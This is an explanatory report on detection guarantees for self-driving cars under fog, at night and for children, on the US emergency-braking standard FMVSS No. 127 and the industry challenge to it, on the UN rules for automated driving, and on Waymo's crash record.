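Other conformal methods do not bound the share of objects that the detector misses. For example, *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* (Ries, Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues, 2026) computes margins for the position of each box and a set of possible labels. The margins help a planner judge how close a detected object might be.

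### Average driving and foggy driving

Suppose 90% of calibration images show clear weather and 10% show fog. At the chosen threshold, the detector misses 15% of objects in clear weather and 65% in fog. The overall miss rate is

0.9 × 15% + 0.1 × 65% = 20%,

so a marginal guarantee of 20% holds. A conditional guarantee for each type of weather would fail badly in fog. Kaur, Jordan and Alaa (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Sets with Improved Conditional Coverage using Trust Scores*, give a medical version of the problem. If 90% of cases are easy to diagnose, a method that covers only those can meet a 90% guarantee and be useless for the hard cases, where doctors most need to know how uncertain a diagnosis is.

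Weather on the road also breaks the method's assumption that the next image a car sees is interchangeable with images from all kinds of weather, because fog can last for a whole trip. A passenger on such a trip relies on a detector that misses 65% of objects throughout, however well it performs on sunny days.

### Why no method can guarantee it for every image

Ideally, the guarantee would hold for every possible image individually. This is impossible in any useful form without assumptions about the data, according to proofs by Vovk and by Lei and Wasserman that Barber and colleagues restate. If an interval must contain the truth with 95% probability at every input, whatever the distribution of the data, its expected length is infinite at almost every input except those that can recur exactly.

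*Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control* (Lee and Ren, 2025) explains the intuition. When inputs vary continuously, the calibration data practically never contain the exact input in question, so they provide no direct information about the errors there. The estimator might be accurate on every calibration image and wildly wrong on this one, and we could not tell from the calibration data. A method whose guarantee must hold for every distribution has to allow for that. For a detector, the equivalent of an infinitely long interval would be to report an object everywhere.

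The proof does not apply if engineers assume that similar inputs have similar errors. The distance-based error bounds of Ataei and colleagues depend on this assumption, but it is hard to justify when estimating whether a pedestrian is present.

Barber and colleagues also consider a weaker aim, a guarantee for every group that makes up at least a share δ of the data. A crude way to get it is to lower the overall miss rate. Even if all the misses fall on one group, that group's miss rate is at most the overall miss rate divided by δ. For example, an overall miss rate of 0.5% keeps the miss rate within 5% for every group that makes up at least 10% of the data. Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do substantially better without further assumptions.

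This approach soon becomes unworkable for a detector. Keeping the miss rate at 20% in every group that makes up 1% of images would require an overall miss rate of 0.2%. In the tests by Taylor and colleagues, the detector missed 11% to 18% of objects even at a threshold close to zero.

### Guarantees for chosen groups

The impossibility result applies to guarantees that must hold for every conceivable group. If engineers name a few groups in advance, such as fog, rain and snow, they can calibrate a separate threshold for each, and the guarantee then holds within each group. This is a worst-case guarantee across the listed groups but only an average one within each, so the detector may still do much worse in dense fog than in thin fog.

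Each group needs its own calibration data, as each region did for the hill-climbing car. Guaranteeing a miss rate of at most 0.1% in a group takes at least 999 labelled images, even if the detector misses nothing in any of them. Four types of weather, day and night, and three types of road make 24 groups, which would need at least 23,976 images in total. Many of these would have to come from rare combinations, such as snow at night on a motorway.

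Groups can also overlap, as when an image shows both fog and a child. Barber and colleagues apply the most cautious bound among all the groups an input belongs to, which Kaur and colleagues note can be very conservative. Bairaktari, Wu and Wu (2025), in *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction*, instead fit one function that adjusts the bound to all the groups at once. The remaining error in each group's coverage shrinks with the square root of the number of examples per group, so halving the error takes four times as many examples. Other researchers had already proved that no method can improve on this rate in general.

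### Separate thresholds for fog and night

Taylor and colleagues applied this to driving using YOLOv8x, a detector trained on everyday photographs, and left the network unchanged. They tested it on DAWN, which has about a thousand real traffic images in fog, rain, snow and sand, and on BDD100K, a large collection of US driving images taken by day and night. They set the miss budget at 20% and checked each threshold on images they had not used for calibration.

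| Test images | How they set the threshold | Objects missed | False alarms per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAWN, fog | One threshold for all weather | 25.1% | – |
| DAWN, each type of weather | Separate threshold for each | 18.8% to 19.4% | 1.6 to 6.2 |
| BDD100K, night | Calibrated on clear days | 28% to 36% | – |
| BDD100K, night | Separate threshold for each night condition | Within the 20% budget | 43 to 117 |

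The single threshold exceeded the miss-rate budget in fog in 98% of 200 random splits, so one unlucky sample does not explain the failure there. With a separate threshold for each type of weather, the miss rates were just below 20%, as the formula predicts for about a hundred calibration images per type.

At night, the guarantee is valid but hardly usable by itself. At 117 false alarms per image, a car that processes ten images a second would get more than a thousand false boxes every second, and a planner that braked for each one could not drive. Some of these may be poorly placed boxes around real objects, since a box that overlaps an object too little also counts as a false alarm.

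The miss-rate budget cannot be much stricter than 20% with this detector, because it never finds 11% to 18% of objects at any threshold. To guarantee a miss rate below that range, engineers would need a better detector or another sensor.

### A price for each missed object

A fixed miss budget leaves the number of false alarms open. Taylor and colleagues therefore propose to set the exchange rate directly. Their parameter λ is the number of false alarms that the user would accept to avoid one missed object. If a box has probability p of being real, keeping it costs 1 − p false alarms on average, and dropping it costs λp. Keeping the box is the cheaper choice when

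p ≥ 1/(1 + λ).

With λ = 1, the software keeps boxes that are at least 50% likely to be real. This threshold falls to 9.1% with λ = 10 and to about 1% with λ = 100.

The rule requires accurate probabilities, which raw confidence scores do not provide. The researchers trained a second, smaller model to estimate p from the detector's output, using 3.34 million boxes from 21,831 BDD100K images. On other BDD100K images, its probabilities were off by 0.11 percentage points on average. On DAWN's fog images, they were too low. Of the boxes near the 9.1% cut, 17% contained real objects, so a car set to λ = 10 would behave near the cut as if λ were about 5 and would drop more real objects than its user intended.

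Separate thresholds for each type of weather brought no gain when the aim was to minimize total cost instead of guaranteeing a miss rate. Their cost was 0.98 to 1.03 times that of a single threshold. The two aims lead to different designs because minimizing cost allows more misses at night if avoiding them would add too many false alarms. In a night image with ten objects, cutting the miss rate from 30% to 20% finds one more object on average, perhaps for several dozen extra false alarms. A user who would accept only ten false alarms per avoided miss would reject that change, and people on the road at night would face the higher miss rate.

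The rule also gives every miss the same penalty, whether the object is a distant parked car or a person in front of the bumper. A safety case would need a penalty that depends on the danger.

The researchers plan to apply conformal risk control to λ itself, separately in each condition. The car would then use the user's λ or the smallest λ that meets the miss budget, whichever is more cautious. This would restore the guarantee that the cost rule lacks. The researchers have not yet done this, the full comparison with simpler thresholds, or the correction of the probabilities in fog.

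### The car has to know the weather

A separate threshold for fog helps only if the car can detect fog. When Taylor and colleagues tried to recognize the weather from the camera image alone, their software could not reliably distinguish fog from other conditions. Unlike the cost rule, the planned guarantee needs a weather label.

A car that is unsure of the current condition could use the lowest threshold among all the conditions it cannot rule out. This keeps the guarantee, because lowering the threshold never increases misses, but it causes extra false alarms in better weather. Night is easier to identify, since the car can use a clock and a light sensor. Even when the car identifies the condition correctly, the images it sees may not be interchangeable with the calibration images. For example, a threshold calibrated only on thin fog may fail in dense fog.

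### Children and adults

Detectors also find some people more easily than others. *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019) found that detectors of the time performed clearly worse on children. In *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023), Li, Chen and colleagues repeated the test with eight neural-network detectors on four sets of street images. They labelled 20,115 pedestrians as adults or children and left out people who were very small in the image or largely hidden.

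| Detector or condition | Adults missed | Children missed |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all eight detectors | 23.8% | 43.9% |
| Average by day | 18.8% | 41.3% |
| Average by night | 37.7% | 63.2% |
| Faster R-CNN | 5.2% | 26.1% |
| YOLOX | 12.6% | 42.5% |
| CSP | 37.7% | 50.4% |
| PRNet | 44.7% | 61.3% |

The miss rate was on average 20.1 percentage points higher for children than for adults, and the difference was significant in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and dataset. An overall miss rate would barely reflect this, because only 591 of the pedestrians, or 3%, were children. The overall miss rate averaged about 24%, and it would have risen to only 26% if the detectors had missed every child.

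The likely cause is size, since children fill smaller boxes in the image and the pedestrians that every detector missed also tended to have small boxes. If so, a detector would have similar trouble with adults who are farther away. But the car has more time to react to a distant adult than to a nearby child who looks the same size in the image.

The other differences were smaller. The detectors missed men and women about equally often by day, but at night they missed 36.6% of women and 33.2% of men, a significant difference. Miss rates did not differ significantly by skin tone on average, although three of the four general-purpose detectors missed light-skinned pedestrians slightly more often. Other studies, however, have found that detectors do worse on people with darker skin.

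For safety, the miss rate of the worst-off group is a better criterion than the difference between groups, because the two criteria can favor different detectors. CSP had the smallest gap between children and adults, 12.7 points, but it missed half of the children. Children are safer with Faster R-CNN, which missed about a quarter of them, even though its gap was 20.8 points.

Later evidence suggests that posture matters too. Khoshkdahan and colleagues did not test age, but they cite an earlier study in which detectors missed children 1.3 to 1.4 times as often as adults. In their own tests, detectors had more trouble with people whose legs were close together, whose arms were straight, or who appeared from the side. The last group is the most worrying, because a person seen from the side is often crossing the road. Hiding someone's legs reduced detection more than hiding the head or upper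 body, which is a concern for people stepping out from behind parked cars. Cascade R-CNN had both the lowest overall miss rate and the smallest differences for all these characteristics.

Unequal treatment can also arise after detection. *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* (2026) studies whether language models that make driving decisions share human drivers' racial and gender biases in deciding when to yield to pedestrians.

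A guarantee for children is harder to provide than one for fog. Fog affects the whole image, so the car can in principle recognize it before choosing a threshold, but the car cannot choose a threshold for children before it has found the child. Engineers could instead calibrate a threshold for each group, using images that contain that group and counting only its missed members, and then apply the lowest threshold to everyone. This would protect each group but cause more false alarms everywhere. It would also need far more data. One of the night datasets contained only 68 labelled children. Even if a detector had found them all, the formula would not allow a miss budget below 1.4%.

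### What a 20% miss budget means for a moving car

A car gets many chances to detect the same pedestrian, so a detector with a 20% miss rate per image may miss far fewer than one pedestrian in five altogether. If misses were independent from one image to the next, it would miss someone in five images in a row only about once in 3,000 cases. But if it always missed the same fifth of pedestrians, perhaps because they wear dark clothes at night, and always found the others, its miss rate per image would still be 20%, and more images would not help. The guarantee allows both cases. Real detectors probably lie somewhere in between, since consecutive images of the same person look much alike.

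Bad weather also leaves less time to detect a pedestrian, because the car needs a longer distance to stop on a wet road. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* calculates that a vehicle at 48 km/h with a reaction time of one second needs 26 m to stop on dry asphalt and 51 m on wet asphalt. If a pedestrian comes into view 80 m ahead and the camera takes ten images a second, the car has about 40 images in which to detect the person on a dry road, but only about the first 22 of these on a wet one. Those are also the images in which the person is furthest away and therefore smallest.

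Additional sensors help to the extent that they fail at different times. If a camera misses 20% of objects and a lidar misses 10%, the two together miss 2% if their failures are independent. If the lidar misses only objects that the camera also misses, the combined miss rate is 10%. Heavy rain can disturb both sensors at once, so engineers would have to calibrate the combined system instead of multiplying the two rates.

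The same applies to the software that follows objects over time. It can remove many false alarms, and so reduce needless braking, by requiring an object to appear in, say, three of five images. But it also removes some real objects, so the 20% guarantee no longer applies to what reaches the planner. Lowering the threshold might also make such software miss more objects, because a false box can lead it to confuse one object with another. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that their method can fail almost completely when lowering the threshold can increase misses. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) develops guarantees for this case.

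A more useful guarantee would apply to each whole approach to a pedestrian. The loss would be 1 if the complete system had not reported the person by the time the car reached its stopping distance, and 0 otherwise. Conformal risk control could handle this without new theory as long as lowering the threshold never caused more failures, but each approach would count as only one example. A limit of one failure in a thousand approaches would require at least 999 recorded approaches in each condition, with no failures among them, and a limit of one in a million would require almost a million.

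## Two safety rules: the US emergency braking standard and the UN regulation on automated driving

In May 2024, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issued Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) No. 127, which will apply to all new light vehicles, both automated and human-driven. A car must brake by itself in a series of track tests and must not touch the dummy car or pedestrian ahead of it on any run. This requirement is close to a limit on failures for each whole approach to a pedestrian, instead of for each image.

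Unlike the US standard, the UN rules on automated driving contain few fixed pass marks. The rules, which UN vehicle regulators adopted on 24 June 2026, require each manufacturer to argue, with evidence, that its system is safe.

### No contact at any tested speed

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) applies the brakes when a collision is imminent and the driver has not reacted or has braked too gently. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) sets out the tests and specifies most of their conditions as ranges rather than single values.

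| Situation | Speed of the tested car | Light |
|---|---|---|
| Stationary car ahead | 10 to 80 km/h, or 70 to 100 km/h if the driver brakes too gently | Day |
| Car ahead moving at 20 km/h | 40 to 80 km/h, or 70 to 100 km/h if the driver brakes too gently | Day |
| Car 12 to 40 m ahead brakes at 0.3 to 0.5 g | 50 or 80 km/h, same as the car ahead | Day |
| Adult walks across from the right | 10 to 60 km/h | Day and night |
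| Adult runs across from the left | 10 to 60 km/h | Day |
| Child runs out from behind parked cars | 10 to 50 km/h | Day |
| Adult stands in the car's path | 10 to 55 km/h | Day and night |
| Adult walks ahead in the same direction | 10 to 65 km/h | Day and night |

NHTSA can test at any value within these ranges, up to 100 km/h (62 mph), so a carmaker has to design for the worst one. The ranges form the admissible set. If the loss is 1 when the car touches the target and 0 otherwise, the standard requires a loss of 0 on every run at every value in the set, with no mention of probability.

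Testing across a range of speeds can expose failures that a few fixed speeds would miss, because the highest speed is not always the hardest. In pedestrian tests that carmakers cited in their objections, the cars failed more than a quarter of the runs at 16 km/h, the lowest speed tested.

NHTSA does not run the tests in rain or snow, or when fog or smoke affects visibility. Outside the tested speeds, the standard requires only that the system operate, at 10 to 145 km/h for a vehicle ahead and 10 to 73 km/h for a pedestrian, and no test measures its performance. Uber's car in Tempe was travelling at about 71 km/h when it detected Elaine Herzberg. The standard requires pedestrian braking to operate at that speed, but all the pedestrian tests are run at lower speeds.

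The car must also warn the driver when it detects a fault or blocked sensor that prevents it from meeting the standard. Like a satellite receiver's alert, this warning is meant to keep the driver from relying on a system that has stopped working.

Two more tests check that the car does not brake unnecessarily. In one, it drives over a steel plate of the kind that covers trenches at roadworks. In the other, it drives between two parked cars. The car travels at 80 km/h in both tests, and the system must add less than 0.25 g (2.5 m/s²) to any braking the driver applies.

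### One car that nearly passed

Several carmakers and their main trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, petitioned NHTSA to relax the standard. In November 2024, NHTSA (2024) refused the main requests, but it clarified some details and corrected an error in the test with the hidden child, which had been harder than intended for very narrow cars.

The two sides drew opposite conclusions from largely the same test results. In NHTSA's 2020 research, no car met all the requirements. In 2023, one car avoided contact in every test except three of the five with a braking car ahead, where it hit the target at about 5 km/h or less. Another car avoided contact in all its runs in the 80 km/h version of that test, with a gap of 12 m. The first car cost less than the market average, and its makers had not designed it for the new standard.

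NHTSA also cited tests by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research group, in which vehicles approached a stationary car at 70 km/h. The share of vehicles that avoided the target on every run rose from 10% for 2023 models to 56% for 2024 models.

The Alliance stressed how many cars failed in NHTSA's research. At 64 km/h and above, fewer than half of the cars avoided the car ahead on every run, and at 72 km/h only two models did. In the dark at 65 km/h, no car avoided the pedestrian on every run.

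NHTSA replied that the law lets it set standards that force makers to improve their technology, so a standard can be valid even if no existing car meets every requirement. That is a fair answer to the claim that the tests are impossible, but the samples are far too small to show that any car can pass every run. A car that passes five runs out of five could still, at 95% confidence, have a failure rate as high as 45%.

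### Passing five runs out of seven

The makers wanted the standard to allow for some variation between runs. They proposed that a car pass if it avoided contact on five runs out of seven or three out of five, or if it failed the first run and then passed the next three. A US consumer rating programme already uses a rule similar to the five-out-of-seven proposal. The table compares how often a car would pass under each proposal and under a rule that allows no failure in seven runs, assuming its runs were independent.

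| Rule | Car that fails 1% of runs | Car that fails 10% | Car that fails 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No failure in seven runs | 93% | 48% | 8% |
| Five out of seven | Over 99.9% | 97% | 65% |
| Three out of five | Over 99.9% | 99% | 84% |
| First run, or the next three | Over 99.9% | 97% | 80% |

All three proposals would keep a good car from failing because of an unlucky run, but they would usually also pass a car that hits the pedestrian in one run out of ten.

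The Alliance's main precedent was FMVSS No. 135, the standard for ordinary brakes, which allows several attempts. NHTSA answered that the standard allows repeated attempts because a human driver presses the pedal in those tests and usually needs three or four stops to get the best performance from the brakes. In the AEB tests, the car brakes by itself, and a robot presses the pedal when a test requires it.

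The Alliance listed many other sources of variation, including clouds, dust, worn dummies, headlight aim and the age of the asphalt. According to its figures, the road's friction coefficient falls from about 0.98 at 2°C to 0.92 at 50°C, which can change the stopping distance by 2.5 to 3 m. This is plausible, since a car braking from 100 km/h at the limit of its grip would need about 40 m to stop at 2°C and 43 m at 50°C.

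NHTSA replied that repeating a test on the same track with the same dummy would not remove differences between tracks or between a dummy and a person. The test conditions already limit other sources of variation, such as temperature and headlight aim. NHTSA left the remaining variation to manufacturers, who can build in whatever safety margin they think they need.

These answers address the track and the test driver better than they address the car's own perception. The Alliance pointed out that, in NHTSA's research at 16 to 40 km/h, the time at which a car started braking varied by at least 0.15 seconds. A car at 40 km/h travels 1.7 m in that time. The car that passed nearly everything also passed some runs of its hardest test and failed others, with no human at the pedal.

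A better reason to refuse the request is that a car on the road has only one chance to avoid a pedestrian. A rule that accepts five successes out of seven would allow two collisions in seven runs, even in ideal weather.

Taken literally, though, the standard requires a car to pass every run, which no maker can prove it will do. The standard sets no limit on the number of runs, and the Alliance complained that NHTSA could keep testing a car until it failed once. A car that fails 1% of its runs has a 37% chance of passing 100 in a row and a 5% chance of passing 300. NHTSA answered that it does not intend the tests to measure durability and will not use them to wear out a car. That answer covers worn tyres and brakes, but a system with a small random failure rate would eventually fail even if nothing wore out. The standard's strictness in practice will depend partly on how many runs NHTSA carries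 out.

A standard would be clearer if it set a maximum failure rate and a fixed number of runs. If the permitted rate were 1%, a car would have to pass about 300 runs without a failure to demonstrate it at 95% confidence. Passing five out of seven runs is much too weak to demonstrate such a rate, and no standard that required a failure rate of zero could verify it.

### Contact below 10 km/h

Toyota and Volkswagen asked NHTSA to accept contact at up to 10 km/h. They argued that NHTSA already tolerates such collisions, because the standard does not require AEB to operate at 10 km/h or below.

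NHTSA called this a false comparison. It had set the minimum operating speed for practical reasons. A driver has more time to react at low speeds, and a car in a crowded car park may have to move very close to other objects. No system that NHTSA tested worked below 5 km/h. But a system that has already started braking can continue until the car stops, so these difficulties do not justify letting the car hit someone at 10 km/h.

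NHTSA also had injury figures. When a car hits a pedestrian at up to 5 mph (8 km/h), the probability of a minor injury is 75%. It is 4% for a moderate injury and 1% for a serious injury or worse. NHTSA estimated that allowing low-speed contact with pedestrians would lead to the following additional harm each year:

- 2,192 minor injuries
- 31 moderate injuries
- 3 serious injuries
- 1 death

It valued this harm at $179.1 million, or 4.9% of the benefits of pedestrian braking under the standard. It gave no similar total for collisions with cars because its data on low-speed crashes between vehicles produced some implausible results.

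Stopping completely takes very little more distance than slowing to 10 km/h. A car braking at 9 m/s² travels 43 cm while slowing from 10 km/h to a standstill, whatever speed it started from. At 80 km/h, a car that must stop before the target therefore has to start braking only 43 cm, or about 0.02 seconds, earlier than a car allowed to hit it at 10 km/h. This is much less than the 0.15-second variation the Alliance described. Allowing contact at 10 km/h would help a car that just failed to stop in time, but it would hardly change how early a system has to decide to brake.

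### Braking for hazards that are not there

The makers' most serious argument was that the standard would increase false alarms. A car that has to avoid every collision must react to weaker evidence. This is like lowering a detector's threshold, which finds more pedestrians but also produces more false detections. If the car brakes hard when nothing is there, the car behind may hit it.

Higher speeds make this harder because the car has to start braking earlier. Braking at 9 m/s², a car has to start 0.6 seconds before it would reach a stationary target if it is travelling at 40 km/h, and 1.2 seconds before at 80 km/h. Toyota pointed out that a system can learn to allow for bends and parked cars but cannot determine what the driver ahead intends to do. Volkswagen made a similar point about pedestrians, who may step back or change direction after the car has begun to brake. In both cases the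 system has correctly detected a real object but also has to predict its movement. Under the standard, failing to brake for a dummy is a violation at any speed in the specified ranges, but the only limits on needless braking are the two false-activation tests.

The Alliance supported its argument with a simulation of the child who runs out from behind parked cars. In one version of this test, the car had to respond within 0.35 seconds to avoid contact. The Alliance argued that a human driver following the car could not react that quickly and would probably cause a rear-end crash.

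As in the formula for a safe following distance, the gap that the driver behind needs depends on their own response time and on how hard each car brakes. If both cars are travelling at 50 km/h, the front car brakes at 9 m/s², and the driver behind responds after one second and brakes at 6 m/s², that gap is about 19 m, whether the front car took 0.35 seconds or a full second to notice the child. Faster automatic braking does add danger if it makes hard stops more frequent, but the simulation did not address how often they would happen.

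NHTSA made this point too, but acknowledged that it lacked the data to quantify how often false alarms occur. In its cost-benefit analysis, it assumed that they would be as frequent under the standard as in existing cars. It conceded that dropping this assumption would reduce the estimated benefits, but judged that the standard would still be worthwhile because those benefits were 17 to 21 times the costs.

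That is a strong argument for having the standard, because false alarms would have to cancel about 94% of the benefits before the costs exceeded what remained. It is a much weaker argument for requiring no contact rather than allowing low-speed contact, because the estimated gain is only 4.9% of the pedestrian benefits. NHTSA's figures for rear-end crashes with a speed difference of 10 mph (16 km/h) give some idea of how quickly that gain could disappear. If those figures apply per crash, 1,000 such crashes would cause 219 minor injuries, 9 moderate ones, 7 serious ones and 1 death.

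Roughly 1,000 to 10,000 extra crashes a year would thus outweigh the estimated gain from ruling out low-speed contact with pedestrians, depending on the weight given to minor injuries relative to serious ones. The United States averaged 1.75 million rear-end crashes a year between 2016 and 2019, so this would be an increase of 0.06% to 0.6%. The calculation is rough because the data on low-speed crashes have problems, and it leaves out the benefits of avoiding contact with other cars. NHTSA's choice is probably still right, because an allowance worth 43 cm of braking would prevent few false alarms, but an increase in crashes too small to predict could reverse the result.

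NHTSA intends to deal with false alarms mainly through defect investigations and recalls. The Alliance considered this unfair, since a carmaker might have made its system more sensitive in order to comply with the rule. NHTSA replied that false alarms arise in too many different ways for a fixed test to cover, and that carmakers have already recalled cars for this fault. Carmakers would therefore have to meet a strict limit on missed pedestrians before selling a car, while needless braking would mostly be discovered afterwards, on public roads.

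### A suspended lawsuit and a later deadline

In January 2025, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2025) asked a federal appeals court in Washington to review the standard. A month later, the Department of Transportation, which includes NHTSA, asked the court to put the case on hold while the department reviewed the standard. The court agreed within four days. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, an analysis by the law firm Nelson Mullins, reports that the case was still on hold in spring 2026, when the department told the court it was preparing to amend the standard.

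NHTSA's proposal, announced on 24 November 2026, would move the deadline for major makers from September 2029 to September 2031, and for small makers from 2030 to 2032. It would also clarify how far test speeds may differ from the intended speed, and add procedures to check that a car can detect a malfunction and warn its driver.

The main evidence in NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* comes from preliminary tests of 2025 models, which had trouble avoiding contact consistently at high speeds and in low light. NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". The announcement gives no failure rates.

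This evidence is weaker than it seems. In 2024, NHTSA dismissed the poor results of existing cars because their makers had not designed them to meet the standard. The same reasoning applies to most 2025 models, which were probably already well into development when NHTSA issued the standard. But NHTSA also relied on how quickly the cars were improving, and if that improvement has slowed, the original deadline is harder to defend.

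Safety groups objected on the same day. In its *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026), Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety called the delay unnecessary and dangerous, and pointed out that automakers already had more than five years to comply. The group found the decision especially puzzling because the same department is speeding up approval of automated vehicles, which also depend on automatic braking. The National Consumers League (2026) opposed the delay too.

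Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety also argue that 90% of new cars already have some form of AEB. This shows that makers can install AEB, but not that their systems meet the standard. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (December 2026) reported that all 20 makers had fulfilled a voluntary 2016 pledge to fit AEB to nearly all their US vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds (4.5 tonnes). The pledge sets lower performance levels than FMVSS No. 127.

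NHTSA estimates that the standard would save hundreds of lives a year once cars comply. With a two-year delay, two more model years may go on sale without meeting it, and cars typically stay in use for well over a decade. The delay will lead to fewer deaths if makers improve their systems anyway. NHTSA is also asking for data on false alarms and the dangers of unexpected braking, which neither side had in 2024. If makers provide the data, the delay will at least help NHTSA assess those risks, which it could not do before.

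### The UN rules: an argument instead of a test

The UN adopted two parallel texts, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26, under different international agreements. It did this so that countries where authorities approve vehicles before sale can use much the same requirements as countries where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified the member countries on 30 July 2026 that the regulation will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object by the end of January 2027.

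The central principle in the January draft of the UN regulation is that an automated driving system must be free from unreasonable safety risk and perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. UN News (2026) reports that manufacturers must show this by running an audited safety management system that covers the whole life of the product and by proving that their test environments, including simulators, are credible. They must also keep monitoring the system's performance after it goes on sale and report the results, and each vehicle must record safety-relevant data.

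The maker presents its evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough in its operating conditions. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a summary on a website that tracks vehicle regulation, this evidence must come from simulation, track tests and real roads. In March 2026, a co-chair of the drafting group said the rules rely more on the safety case, the management system and monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks, as GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* records.

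A safety case can cover things that the US tests leave out. It can deal with rain, false alarms and a child running out at night, and include the kinds of bound described in the earlier sections, such as a protection level for position or a miss rate for each type of weather. The assessor can also ask what happens if an assumption fails. In Tempe, a serious safety case would have had to explain how the software would handle people crossing outside a crosswalk.

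The disadvantage of this approach is that the verdict depends heavily on the assessor. Two competent engineers can read the same safety case and disagree about whether the remaining risk is reasonable, whereas they would agree on whether a car knocked over a test dummy. A maker that chooses which scenarios to analyse may also overlook the situations its engineers missed in the design. A fixed test does not depend on which situations the maker thought of, so the two approaches would complement each other well.

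In May 2026, the organization Sentient Futures proposed including animals in the definition of a road user. The draft already described animal behaviour in as much detail as that of pedestrians and cyclists, but some experts asked whether vehicles would then have to respond to insects, and they postponed the decision.

### Careful in every situation, or careful on average?

A requirement to match a careful driver can mean that the system must match the driver in every situation, or only over all its driving taken together. The invented figures below show how far the two interpretations can differ.

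| Situation | Share of distance | Careful driver, crashes per million km | Automated system, crashes per million km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary driving | 99% | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Pedestrians crossing in the dark | 1% | 20 | 40 |
| All driving | 100% | 1.19 | 0.90 |

On average, the system has about 25% fewer crashes than the careful driver, but it is twice as dangerous for pedestrians who cross in the dark. If it matched the driver in both situations, it would also match the driver on average for the same mix of driving, but the reverse is not true.

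The phrase "at least at the level of a competent and careful human driver" fits either meaning, and the proposals for official guidance leave makers considerable freedom. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) summarizes a British proposal of May 2026 that would have each maker explain how it defines and applies the standard. The maker could compare its system with a model of a reference driver or start from how careful drivers behave. A revised version in the same document describes the careful driver as a general concept and adds that no single approach is presumed better.

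An automated car can be compared with a reference driver one scenario at a time. Suppose the reference driver responds in one second and brakes at 7 m/s². At 50 km/h, this driver needs about 28 m to stop. If a pedestrian steps out 30 m ahead, an automated car would have to avoid the collision. If the pedestrian steps out 20 m ahead, the reference driver would hit them at about 37 km/h, so a manufacturer could argue that the collision was unavoidable.

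A car that responds in 0.35 seconds and brakes at 9 m/s² would stop within 16 m and avoid both collisions. In a few situations, the US standard therefore seems to require more of an ordinary new car than the comparison with a careful human would require of a fully automated one. But requiring freedom from unreasonable risk could remove this difference, because an assessor could consider it unreasonable to hit a person when available technology would have prevented the collision.

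According to the document list on GlobalAutoRegs, the guidance document that the UN's working party on automated vehicles submitted in November 2026 covers performance in normal, critical and failure situations separately. This suggests that a maker will have to justify its system's behaviour in each kind of situation, and that a good overall average will not be enough. Within one kind, however, the maker could probably still rely on an average. "Critical situations" include both a car cutting in by day and a child running out at night, and the first is likely to be far more common in any maker's data. Most plausibly, the rules require both kinds of evidence but let makers and authorities decide how finely to divide the situations.

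That division matters as much here as it did for miss rates in fog and at night. If authorities want a worst-case guarantee, they will have to name the groups that need separate evidence, such as children, cyclists and people crossing in the dark. The same working party began work on this in September 2026, when it set up a task force to exchange information about relevant scenarios, and a series of workshops on how to apply the rules started in October. China is basing its national regulation on the global text, with additional and more detailed provisions. The United States has so far chosen voluntary guidance, and NHTSA is collecting comments until at least July 2027 on topics that include safety cases.

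New software designs could make the evidence harder to produce. Japan has asked the drafting group to consider end-to-end systems, in which one neural network performs the whole task from perception to driving decisions. In its paper, Japan notes that the reasons for such a system's decisions are hard to see and that its behaviour can be hard to reproduce. These systems may not output a separate estimate of a pedestrian's position or speed, so an engineer could not bound its error. The maker would have to argue from the behaviour of the whole vehicle, and each test drive or simulated encounter is only one example of that behaviour.

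Monitoring after sale can fill some of the gaps, but crashes are too rare to reveal problems quickly, so the European Commission has proposed also tracking warning signs, such as short following distances. It tested two of them on a large set of recorded drives with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Given one crash and one stretch of normal driving, following distance identified the crash about 88% of the time and time to collision about 83%, compared with 50% for guessing. These measures can give an early warning that a fleet is driving too close to others. They would not have helped in Tempe, where any time to collision the software calculated from its own forecast would have looked safe until 1.5 seconds before impact.

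## Waymo's record: a low average crash rate with repeated failures in particular situations

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in 15 US cities. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in the five areas where it tracks crash rates. They had 82% fewer crashes with injuries, and 95% fewer with serious or fatal injuries, than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. But the cars have also repeatedly passed stopped school buses and driven into closed freeway lanes, and both problems continued after Waymo changed the software to prevent them.

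### Crashes compared with human drivers

Waymo publishes the comparison on its website, along with the data behind it.

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% fewer |
| Injury, pedestrian involved | 93 | 7 | 93% fewer |
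| Injury, cyclist involved | 65 | 9 | 86% fewer |
| Injury, vehicles colliding at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% fewer |
| Injury, rear-end collision | 169 | 88 | 48% fewer |

The counts in the top three rows are estimates from Waymo's rounded figures. With only three serious crashes, the size of that reduction is uncertain. If the human figure is exact, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction is about 85% to 99%.

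Rear-end collisions make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. The counts include every crash regardless of fault, whether the Waymo was hit from behind or hit the car ahead. They don't show whether needless braking contributed.

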